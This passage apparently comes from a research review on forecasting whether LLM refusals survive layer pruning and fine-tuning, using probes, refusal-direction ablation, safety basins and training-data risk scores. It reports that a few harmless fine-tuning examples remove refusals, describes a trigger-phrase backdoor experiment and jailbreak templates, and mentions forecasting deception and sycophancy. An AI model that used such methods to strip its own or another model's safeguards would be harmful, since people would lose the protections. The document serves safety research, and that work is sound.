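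$$v_\ell = \arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1}\; v^\top\big(\Sigma_\ell^{\text{chat}} - \alpha\,\Sigma_\ell^{\text{base}}\big)v.$$

Each $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix, so $v^\top \Sigma v$ is the variance of the activations along $v$. The constant $\alpha$, which the team set to 100, is the penalty for variance in the base model. Suppose the variance along one direction is 50 in the chat model and 1 in the base model, and the variance along another is 2 in the chat model and 0.01 in the base model. The first direction scores $50 - 100 \times 1 = -50$ and the second scores $2 - 100 \times 0.01 = 1$. Contrastive PCA picks the second, although the chat model's variance along it is 25 times smaller. With so large a penalty, the method finds directions along which the base model's activations barely vary, and safety training may have added these directions.

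The fit does not use the labels "harmful" and "benign", except that the team picked $\alpha$ by how well a probe could separate the two classes. The labels matter in the next step, which measures how far apart the classes lie along $v_\ell$. *Cohen's d* is the difference between their average positions, divided by their pooled standard deviation:

$$d_\ell = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful},\ell} - \mu_{\text{benign},\ell}}{s_{\text{pooled},\ell}}.$$

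For two bell curves of equal width, a $d$ of 2.9 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.98. The score then combines this separation with the layer's depth and with the refusal direction $\hat r_\ell$, the difference of averages at that layer:

$$\mathrm{GFS} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\ell}{L}\,\lvert d_\ell\rvert\,\big(1 - \lvert\cos(v_\ell, \hat r_\ell)\rvert\big).$$

The factor $\ell/L$ gives later layers more weight. The last factor reduces a layer's contribution if its contrastive direction is close to the refusal direction. An invented two-layer model shows how the terms combine.

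| Layer | Depth weight | Separation | Overlap with refusal direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 1 × 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 |

The score is 2.9. If the separation at layer 2 rose from 3 to 4, the score would rise to 3.7. If the overlap at layer 2 rose from 0.2 to 0.8 instead, the score would fall to 1.1.

Stronger separation therefore counts as a sign of fragility rather than safety. The reasoning is that if refusal depends on a few directions, a small change to the weights may disrupt it. That is possible, but the frozen-probe results in the previous section support only the weaker claim that separation does not protect refusal.

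Pruning can also lower the score just by removing a term from the sum. If a developer deletes layer 1 from the example and the values at layer 2 stay the same, the score falls from 2.9 to 2.4, and the pruned model would look less fragile.

### Separation without control

The team also trained ordinary logistic probes on four models. The table lists the probes' accuracy, the separation along the contrastive direction on held-out prompts, and the share of harmful requests each model helped with before and after the fine-tuning test described below.

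| Model | Probe accuracy | Held-out separation | Harmful compliance before | Harmful compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.937 | 3.23 | 30% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.959 | 2.97 | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.904 | 2.71 | 84% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.926 | 2.88 | 2% | 68% |

Mistral complied with most harmful requests even before fine-tuning, although a probe classified 90% of the prompts correctly. Qwen had the most accurate probe but lost all its refusals. Some of the probes' accuracy may come from the prompts' wording. The harmful prompts include AdvBench and the benign ones include Alpaca, two datasets that a classifier can separate almost perfectly using words alone, and *Skin-Deep* reports no lexical baseline.

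The team tested whether the directions affect behaviour by removing one at a time at a single layer and counting refusals of 100 AdvBench prompts. They compared the contrastive direction with the refusal direction, the direction of greatest variance in the chat model (ordinary PCA) and a random direction. All figures are refusal rates in percent. Bold marks a fall where the 95% confidence intervals before and after removal do not overlap.

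| Model | Before | Ordinary PCA | Contrastive PCA | Refusal direction | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | **2** | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 | 84 | 86 | **68** | 86 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 31 | **8** | **9** | **13** | 28 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 22 | 17 | 11 | **6** | 21 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96 | 93 | 96 | 92 | 96 |

At least one direction reduced refusal in four of the six models, but which direction did so varied by model. The contrastive direction had a clear effect only in Mistral v0.2. The score uses that direction's separation, so for most of these models it measures something that refusal does not visibly depend on.

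The results for the two models without a clear effect are hard to interpret. Mistral v0.3 had almost no refusals to lose. Gemma had many, but its later layers may have restored what the team removed at one layer.

The low starting rates are odd too. Llama 3.1 8B refused only 14% of the AdvBench prompts, whereas it refused at least 91% in Lee and colleagues' harmful fine-tuning experiments. A missing chat template could explain the difference. If so, the ablations tested these models in an unusual condition.

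### Two hundred harmless examples

To test the forecast, the team fine-tuned seven models with LoRA on 5 to 200 harmless Alpaca instructions. They then measured compliance on 50 harmful prompts, using a guard model and a search for telltale phrases. Before fine-tuning, five of the seven models complied with at most 10% of these prompts. The table lists these five from highest to lowest score, with harmful compliance in percent.

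| Model | Fragility score | Before | 5 examples | 10 examples | 150 examples | 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 2.285 | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.899 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.670 | 0 | 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.468 | 4 | 2 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.315 | 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 68 |

After fine-tuning on 200 examples, every model except Gemma complied with all the harmful prompts. Gemma, which had the lowest score, complied with an average of 68% over three runs (range 48% to 80%).

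This is the only evidence that the score forecasts anything, and it rests on one model. A random ranking of five models would put Gemma last one time in five. Qwen2.5 3B, which had the next-lowest score, lost every refusal despite scoring only 0.15 more than Gemma. Scores ranged from 0.16 to 2.33 across the sixteen models the team ranked.

Gemma's advantage also appears only at 200 training examples. With 10 to 150 examples, it complied with everything, and at 10 it did slightly worse than Qwen2.5 3B. A developer who stopped at 150 would have concluded that the score had failed. The score doesn't depend on the amount of training, so it can't explain why some refusals came back at 200. The result at five examples is a little more encouraging, because only the highest-scoring model's refusals had broken down by then. But that was a single run, and a pattern could have turned up at any of seven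 training sizes.

Four of the five models are at 100%, so the test cannot show whether the score ranks them correctly. Gentler fine-tuning might have produced different results for each. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, LoRA training on 100 ordinary instructions did not harm the refusals of Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B. The two studies used different training settings and judges, but their outcomes differ so much that a forecast fitted to one protocol could be useless for the other.

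The result also does not support the idea that strong separation makes refusal fragile. Gemma's largest separation in any layer is 3.38, second only to Tulu's among the five models. Its low score comes more from the last factor in the formula, because its contrastive direction overlaps with the refusal direction more than in the other three models in the first table. The team states that the experiments do not show that this overlap protects a model.

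The formula adds up contributions from every layer, but the published scores look more like averages. Llama's held-out separation is 3.23, while its total over 32 layers is 1.597. If the scores are weighted averages, the formula as printed would multiply each by $(L+1)/2$. Because Gemma has 42 layers, its score would move from the lowest of the five to the third lowest, above Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 3B.

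*Skin-Deep* presents the result as an association, "not a calibrated forecast across attacks, update sizes, or training recipes". The experiments did not include layer pruning, so they don't show whether the association holds for a model that has lost a quarter of its layers.

The score is still practical because it needs only activations from two existing models, and the layer-by-layer values behind it can be inspected. It also makes predictions that nobody has checked. Three models score lower than Gemma, and one of them, Mistral Nemo 12B, scores far lower at 0.160. If the score works, fine-tuning should hardly affect Nemo's refusals. The four highest scores belong to models trained with direct preference optimisation, but three of those models come from the Mistral family, so the ranking doesn't show whether the high scores are due to the training method or the family.

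### Which layers fine-tuning will change

Another early diagnostic has firmer evidence behind it but answers a narrower question. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, forecast which layers matter most to what a model learns in fine-tuning. They use *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same set of prompts. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold the two layers' activations for each prompt, with the averages subtracted, then

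$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value is 1 if the arrangements differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. For each layer, the team averages its CKA with the layers just before and after it. A low average marks a layer where the arrangement of prompts changes sharply. In Llama 2 7B Chat, these layers lie between 8 and 14, and little changes after layer 15.

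They then fine-tuned five chat models on five datasets each. After every run, they restored the original weights in one small group of layers at a time and measured how much the loss on the new task rose. Layers with lower CKA before fine-tuning generally raised the loss more when restored. The rank correlation between CKA and the rise in loss was between −0.51 and −0.97 in all 25 combinations of model and dataset. In the base version of Llama 2 7B, it was much weaker, between −0.31 and 0.15.

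So activations contain some advance information about fine-tuning, but whether they predict refusal's survival is a separate question. The closest test involves a backdoor. The team trained chat models on 107 harmful instructions. Half included a trigger phrase and were paired with harmful answers, and the rest were paired with safe answers. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 gave the worst harmfulness rating.

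| Model | All layers trained | Five high-CKA layers frozen | Five low-CKA layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 35.0% | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 22.0% | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 74.3% | 51.7% | 42.7% |

Freezing the layers identified using CKA helped more than freezing other layers, but Phi-3 still gave the worst kind of answer 43% of the time. Freezing layers may also fail to protect a model against heavier training, as happened when Lee and colleagues froze the lower layers of Llama 3.1.

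Pruning methods mostly remove deep layers, so a typical cut would probably spare most of the low-CKA layers, and healing would then change those same layers.

### How far the weights can move

An older approach perturbs the weights directly. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights of four chat models in random directions and counted how many harmful prompts the models stopped refusing. Small moves made almost no difference, but with larger ones refusal collapsed abruptly. They call the safe region around the original weights a *safety basin*.

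Their measure, VISAGE, averages the safety margin over these moves. Let $S(\alpha)$ be the percentage of harmful prompts that a model does not refuse after a move of size $\alpha$, where $\alpha = 0.5$ means half the size of the weights themselves. Then

$$\mathrm{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-0.5,\,0.5)}\big[\,100 - S(\alpha)\;\big|\;S(\alpha) < 100\,\big].$$

The condition leaves out every move after which the model refuses nothing. Suppose one model refuses everything for moves up to 0.1 and nothing beyond that, while another refuses everything up to 0.4 and nothing beyond. Both score a perfect 100, although the second tolerates moves four times as large. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as the basin's average depth and suggest width as a separate measure. Width seems to matter more for a forecast about fine-tuning.

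They tested the forecast by fine-tuning two models on a few harmful examples. The last three columns give the percentage of 520 AdvBench prompts that each model failed to refuse.

| Model | VISAGE | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 85.3 | 85.2 | 90.2 | 95.4 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 73.3 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 96.7 |

VISAGE ranked the two models correctly, but chance alone would do so half the time. Both models had lost nearly all their refusals, and they differed by at most four points. The score also depends on the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). Without one, the score of Mistral 7B v0.1 fell from 74.1 to 20.8, although its weights were the same. VISAGE also takes more compute than a probe, because three directions, 20 steps and 80 prompts require about 4,800 answers for each model.

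Fine-tuning does not change weights at random, which limits any measure of this type. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of changing the weights of Qwen2.5 7B. They report with 99% confidence that at least 90% of small random changes leave its safety score unchanged. But a change in the direction chosen to do the most damage ruined every ability at the smallest step they tried. The safe region for fine-tuning on Alpaca was wider than in that worst direction but narrower than for random changes. Ten steps on harmful data quickly destroyed refusal but left maths and coding intact. How far the weights can safely move therefore depends on the direction, which is determined by the training data.

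### Scoring the training data

If the data set the direction, a forecast can start from them instead. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* gives every training example a risk score, by asking which way a single training step on it would move the weights. The method first builds two reference directions. The danger direction $V^{\text{danger}}$ is the change in weights produced by fine-tuning the model on harmful answers. The safety direction $V^{\text{safety}}$ is the change produced by training it to prefer safe ones. For an example $z$, let $\Delta W_m(z)$ be the change that one step would make to weight matrix $m$. With every direction scaled to length one, marked by a hat, the score is

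$$\mathrm{SQSD}(z) = \sum_m \Big\langle \widehat{\Delta W}_m(z),\; \hat V^{\text{danger}}_m - \hat V^{\text{safety}}_m \Big\rangle.$$

If the step has a cosine of 0.3 with the danger direction and −0.1 with the safety direction in one matrix, that matrix adds 0.4 to the score. Unless the steps are scaled, examples with short answers get high scores whether or not they are risky.

To test the scores, the researchers used them to rank the examples in two harmless datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They drew five subsets of 1,000 examples from each dataset, ranging from the riskiest to the safest, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on each subset. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after training on Dolly.

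| Model | Riskiest | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 45.3 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

Within each row, the starting model, number of examples and data source are the same, but the outcomes differ. For Qwen3, they range from 3% to 71%. No measure of the original model alone could distinguish these outcomes, as with the healing mixtures of Dhoka and colleagues.

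The success rate fell steadily from the riskiest to the safest subset in 10 of 12 tests, which covered three models, two datasets and two versions of the danger direction. A much simpler method, which uses a ready-made reward model to rate how safe each example looks, produced an average gap of 44 points between the riskiest and safest subsets, compared with 50 for SQSD. But it was much worse at ordering the subsets in between.

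SQSD needs more preparation than a probe because the developer has to train a harmful version of the model and a safe one, then compute a gradient for every example. But scores computed on Qwen3 8B also ranked the subsets correctly for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, and scores transferred between Qwen and Llama in both directions. A developer might therefore be able to score healing data on the original model and use the ranking for a pruned one, although the researchers did not try this.

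The same experiments show that refusal can fail late in fine-tuning. As Qwen3 8B trained on Dolly, its weights first moved quickly along the danger direction, while a safety rating fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the weights moved more slowly, but the rating dropped below 1. This fits the idea of a basin with a steep edge, so a short trial run could end before any damage is visible.

Gradient scoring is now practical for full-sized datasets. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored the 939,343 examples of the Tulu 3 training set in about an hour on eight H100 processors by computing gradients only for the top four layers. Leaving out the fifth of the data whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers cut the success of an optimised suffix attack by up to 22%. The discarded examples included failed tool calls and arithmetic told as a story, which no content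 filter would flag. *DataShield* (2026) uses activations instead of gradients, measuring how far each example shifts them towards compliance, so it is the closest of these methods to a probe.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) directly compares information about the data with information about the model. The task is to forecast whether fine-tuning will make failures such as deception or sycophancy more common, as measured by multiple-choice questions. The benchmark covers 17 models and 32 datasets, and the final test used models and datasets that the forecaster had not seen. The forecaster combines a language model's reading of the training data with past failure rates and the target model's behaviour before fine-tuning. It reached an AUROC of 0.801. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, was 0.134, compared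 with about 0.17 for always forecasting the overall rate of 22%.

The dataset explained more of the variation in outcomes than the model or the type of failure did. The model's failure rate before fine-tuning, used alone, had an AUROC of 0.410, which is worse than guessing, so good behaviour before fine-tuning was no sign that it would last. A probe might do better, since it uses the model's activations and the failure rate is based only on its answers.

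## How to run such a forecast and score it

A small experiment could settle whether a probe forecasts refusal better than past behaviour does. Dhoka and colleagues used laptop graphics cards with 8 GB of memory for most of their work on Llama and Qwen, and adding probes to a study like theirs would take minutes. It is harder to choose configurations whose outcomes differ, and to commit to the forecast before anyone has seen those outcomes.

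### The experiment

A research team would need chat models from at least six families. A score with no predictive value would rank four families in the correct order by chance one time in 24, but six families only one time in 720.

The team would test each model intact, with one layer removed, with about an eighth of its layers removed and with about a quarter removed. The intact version shows what fine-tuning does without pruning. Each version then goes through three separate fine-tuning runs of one million tokens:

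1. General instructions, with a sixth of the tokens given to harmful requests and refusals.
2. The same instructions, with more ordinary ones in place of the safety examples and any stray refusals taken out.
3. A single task, such as grade-school maths. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B complied with more harmful requests after training on maths, film-review sentiment or code.

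Six models, four depths and three datasets make 72 configurations. With three random seeds each, the experiment takes 216 runs and 216 million training tokens, a token total within the range that Gromov and colleagues used to heal a single model.

The team measures refusal in the original model, after pruning, and again after fine-tuning. Each test uses 250 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones on matching topics. Each set of 250 gives a margin of error of about 6 points for a refusal rate near 50%, compared with 10 points for 100 prompts. The team reports the refusal rate, over-refusal, the refusal gap and harmful compliance, and counts broken answers separately.

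Jailbreaks should be tested separately, because they can add to the effect of reducing a model's depth. In one set of runs by Azizi and colleagues, the strongest jailbreak template raised the harmful compliance of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking from 8% to 72% at full depth. Running only one loop without a template raised it to 45%, and doing both raised it to 83%.

Before pruning anything, the team writes down the forecast, which must specify the prompts, the layer, the token position and the formula that converts a score into a refusal rate. Token position, for example, can greatly change how well a probe separates prompts. In *Skin-Deep*, Lee and colleagues found that harmful and benign prompts lay 7.3 standard deviations apart at the last token in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.24 apart at the first. The forecast also needs a definition of survival, such as the final model keeping at least 90% of its original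 refusal rate while over-refusal rises by no more than 10 points.

The team could run three model families first to get outcomes for fitting the formula, then publish forecasts for the other three before modifying those models. There is a useful precedent in the work of Dhoka and colleagues, who fixed their two main measures in a dated public commit before their planning method had any test results and labelled most of their later comparisons as exploratory.

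### Predictors from the original model

The most obvious predictor is the AUROC of a harmfulness probe fitted to the activations that enter the first deleted layer. However, this score hardly varies from layer to layer, so it doesn't help a developer choose where to cut. Wang and colleagues compared probes at the first, middle and last layers, and all three scored high on familiar data.

A second candidate is the probe's margin over a lexical baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) takes the probe's best score and subtracts the score of the strongest baseline that has no access to the activations. The baseline has to be strong. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tries four: single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length alone. The baseline using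 character sequences did best.

The margin can be small or negative. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier that saw only words and word pairs detected jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.981, while a method using activations reached 0.932 on one model and 0.669 on another. The margin is therefore a good check on whether a probe is worth using. But it cannot improve a ranking of models tested on the same prompts, because the lexical baseline is the same for all of them and subtracting it leaves their order unchanged.

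A refusal probe comes closer to measuring the behaviour of interest, but only if the prompts include some that the model gets wrong, such as the benign XSTest questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B refused.

Directional ablation gives a fourth number, the drop in the refusal rate when the team removes the refusal direction. It's unclear whether a large drop should count for or against refusals surviving, so the team would have to choose in advance. A large drop shows that the model uses the direction, but it may also mean that refusal depends on a single fragile component. Azizi and colleagues take the second view, but their data fit it only loosely. Of their three models, the one with the middle drop, 23 points, lost the most refusal at one loop.

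The last candidate is the cosine similarity between the refusal directions at the cut and at the last layer. A low value would suggest that the deleted layers were still turning the signal into its final form, as the missing loops seemed to do in looped models.

These five numbers don't depend on the fine-tuning data, so the formula also needs an input that describes the dataset. Similarity between the training data and the test may not be enough, since *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) found that its correlation with the average gain from fine-tuning was only 0.112. The share of safety examples in the dataset, or the risk scores of *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, would be more promising.

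### Rival forecasts and what they cost

A probe's forecast has to beat forecasts made without a probe. The simplest of these assumes that the refusal rate will stay the same as the original model's. For the Qwen model that Dhoka and colleagues healed on three mixtures, that forecast would have been off by an average of 26 points.

How well a model's score before fine-tuning predicts its score afterward varies widely between abilities. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared models' accuracy after pretraining with their accuracy after supervised fine-tuning. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the correlation was 0.99. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it was −0.34 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.53 for models with 1 billion. A fairer version of the rival forecast would therefore fit a line from the original refusal rates to the later ones, to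 account for how much refusal usually drops.

The developer can also test the pruned model directly. Deleting layers takes almost no work, since the software only has to skip them, and the pruned model can answer the same prompts within minutes. This test measures whether the pruned model still uses the harmfulness signal, so the developer doesn't need to forecast that. The effect of fine-tuning remains uncertain, since it can undo the damage that the test finds, as it did in SmolLM2. If the pruned model can't write coherent text, the developer can instead compare the probabilities it assigns to a complying sentence and a refusal, as Azizi and colleagues did, although that measure agreed only partly with their other measures.

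A short pilot run is the strongest alternative to a probe, because its results depend on the training data. Dhoka and colleagues' pilots, which used up to 300,000 tokens, correctly showed which parameters to train in all four model families but predicted poorly for abilities that recover slowly. The curve fitted to Qwen's pilots levelled off at 10% of the model's original maths score, but longer training recovered 29%. A pilot could similarly miss a loss of refusals that happens late in training.

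The table compares the compute needed for 500 prompts, assuming 30 tokens per prompt and 200 per answer. The last column converts everything into training tokens, using the rough rule that training on a token takes three times as much compute as reading or writing one.

| Forecast | Answers generated | Training tokens | Total cost in training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness probe, with or without the lexical margin | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
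| Agreement of refusal directions | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Refusal probe | 500 | 0 | 38,000 |
| Ablation, before and after | 1,000 | 0 | 77,000 |
| No change | 500 | 0 | 38,000 |
| Refusal test of the pruned model | 500 | 0 | 38,000 |
| Pilot run | 500 | 300,000 | 338,000 |
| One full run | 500 | 1,000,000 | 1,038,000 |

By this estimate, a full run takes about 200 times as much compute as a harmfulness probe but only three times as much as a pilot. Ablation takes twice as much compute as testing the pruned model, and testing the pruned model answers the question more directly. Running times will differ by other ratios, because a model reads a prompt all at once but writes its answers one token at a time.

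For a developer with one cut and one dataset, the probe saves too little to matter, but the saving grows with the number of options. Testing ten cuts with five datasets would take 50 pilots, or about 17 million training tokens. One pass through the original model supplies the activations for all ten cuts, but it provides no information about the five datasets.

### What earlier forecasts of fine-tuning teach

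Computer vision researchers have worked for years on a similar problem, predicting which of many pretrained models will do best on a new task without fine-tuning them all. This field, *transferability estimation*, has produced many scores that take little compute to calculate, but its record gives reason for caution.

An early score, LEEP (2020), runs the new images through a pretrained classifier and records how often each of its old labels occurs with each new one. It then measures how well the old labels predict the new ones. You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, replaced the old labels with activations, which makes their score a close relative of a linear probe. With activations $F$, labels $y$ and probe weights $w$, they compute

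$$p(y \mid F) = \int p(w)\,p(y \mid F, w)\,dw.$$

An ordinary probe measures how well the best weights fit. LogME averages the fit over all possible weights, so a model scores low if only a few settings fit well. The score is the logarithm of this average, with the assumed noise levels chosen to maximize it.

LogME was fast and seemed to work. On a language task, it took 1,157 seconds, including 1,130 to extract activations, while fine-tuning with a search for good settings took 100,200 seconds. *LPASS* found a similar saving for its probes. On nine image datasets, LogME's rank correlation with fine-tuned accuracy was about 0.5 at worst and usually 0.7 or 0.8.

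Many successors followed. *ModelLens* (2026) distinguishes between scores computed in a single pass through the data and rankers trained on past results. *LEAD* (2025) tries to model how fine-tuning will shift a classifier's outputs, which a score based on fixed activations leaves out.

Independent tests have been less favorable. *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (2022) found that one score beat another in every experiment on one street-scene dataset and lost to it in every experiment on a different dataset. *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (Claßen, Sourget and colleagues, 2026) tested seven scores, including LEEP and LogME, and found low agreement with the true rankings on all eight target datasets. LogME ranked the same source model best on some small random samples of a breast ultrasound dataset and worst on another.

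The true rankings were unstable too. One source model came third, sixth or tenth on the ultrasound task, depending on which images the team used for fine-tuning. Another came second or eleventh, depending on whether the team optimised and ranked by accuracy or by AUROC. A refusal forecast could therefore look good or bad by chance if each configuration is run only once and scored on a single measure.

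Prediction was also easier for those scores than it would be for most refusal forecasts, because fine-tuning in these studies trains the model to produce the same labels that the score uses.

### Scoring the forecast

*Mean absolute error* is the easiest score to interpret. If $R_i$ is the refusal rate after fine-tuning in configuration $i$ and $\hat R_i$ is the forecast, then

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\hat R_i - R_i\big|.$$

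An error of 0.10 means that forecasts are off by 10 percentage points on average. The team should report the probe's error relative to the errors of rival forecasts, for example as $1 - \mathrm{MAE}_{\text{probe}}/\mathrm{MAE}_{\text{rival}}$, because whether 0.10 is good depends on how well the rivals do. This ratio is 0 if the probe matches the rival and negative if it does worse. Zhu and colleagues report a similar ratio, but their rival is a regression on random numbers, which is much easier to beat. The team should compute the error separately for over-refusal and harmful compliance, because a combined error can look good even when the forecast for one of them is bad.

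A developer who only wants to pick the best cut needs the right order more than the right numbers. *Kendall's tau* compares every pair of configurations:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

If there are no ties, a randomly chosen pair is in the right order with probability $(\tau+1)/2$, so a tau of 0.5 means a 75% chance. You et al. prefer a weighted version that emphasises the best models, which suits model selection but not safety, where the worst models matter most. The choice of coefficient can also change the result, and Claßen et al. found that three common ones differed by up to 0.227 in some cases.

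A forecast can have a high rank correlation and still put a bad configuration on top. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (2026) therefore measures the performance gap between the model a method selects and the best one available. For refusal, the team could also count false reassurances, which are configurations that were forecast to be safe but then lost their refusals.

If the forecast is a probability, the team should check its *calibration*. Among configurations given an 80% chance of surviving, about 80% should survive. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the forecast separates configurations that survive from those that don't. Forecast ranges need a similar check, since an 80% range should contain the outcome about 80% of the time.

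All of these scores should come from model families that were not used to fit the formula. Zhu and colleagues used ordinary five-fold cross-validation, so when they tested the formula on one damaged copy of a model, the training data almost certainly included other damaged copies of the same model. The formula might have learned to recognise the base model, in which case it would fail on a new one.

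The 72 configurations are also not independent, because twelve come from each model. The team should therefore calculate its margins of error by resampling families and seeds as well as prompts. This can change the conclusion. Dhoka and colleagues found four significant improvements in each model's weakest ability when they resampled only test items, but one when they also resampled seeds.

### An invented example

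Suppose a team prunes three models, A, B and C, then fine-tunes each one twice, once with safety examples and once without. The numbers below are invented to show how the scores work. The probe's AUROC lies between 0.95 and 0.99, and the final refusal rate lies between 0.05 and 0.95.

| Configuration | Original refusal | Probe AUROC | Refusal after pilot | Final refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with safety data | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
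| A, without | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| B, with safety data | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| B, without | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| C, with safety data | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| C, without | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The probe forecast follows *LPASS*. It is the model's AUROC plus the average gap (final refusal minus AUROC) in the other two models. For model A, the four gaps from B and C are −0.14, −0.94, −0.05 and −0.35, which average −0.37. The forecast is 0.97 − 0.37 = 0.60 for both of A's configurations, so the errors are 0.35 and 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.73 for B and 0.52 for C.

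| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Probe plus offset | 0.31 | −0.27 |
| No change | 0.32 | +0.27 |
| Pilot run | 0.16 | +0.87 |

The probe's error is about the same as that of assuming no change, and it ranks the configurations slightly worse than chance. Forecasting the average refusal rate of the other two models, without the probe, gives an error of 0.30. The probe's forecast is nearly the same as this average because the AUROC is nearly constant, and adding an offset to a constant gives another constant, which can at best match the average outcome.

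A steeper formula would not make the probe's forecasts reliable, because it would also magnify the sampling error in AUROC. Mapping AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99 onto refusal rates of 0.05 to 0.95 would multiply every difference by 22.5. With 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, an AUROC near 0.97 has a standard error of about 0.008, which would become 18 percentage points in the forecast refusal rate. The ranking of the three models is also uncertain, since neighbouring scores are less than two standard errors apart if the errors are independent. Claßen and colleagues had the same problem on one of their datasets, where every fine-tuned model had an AUROC of at least 0.99 and the ranking depended on tiny differences.

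Even a perfect measurement of the original model would leave some of the failure. It gives only one forecast per model, while the outcomes differ by 0.60 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.30 for C. The lowest possible error is therefore 0.28 and the highest possible tau is 0.27, which the no-change forecast already reaches.

A fairer test would tell the forecaster which dataset the team will use. With a separate offset for each kind of healing data, the probe's error falls from 0.31 to 0.19. But knowing the dataset also helps a forecast without a probe. Averaging the other two models' refusal rates after the same kind of healing gives an error of 0.17, so in this example the whole improvement comes from knowing the data.
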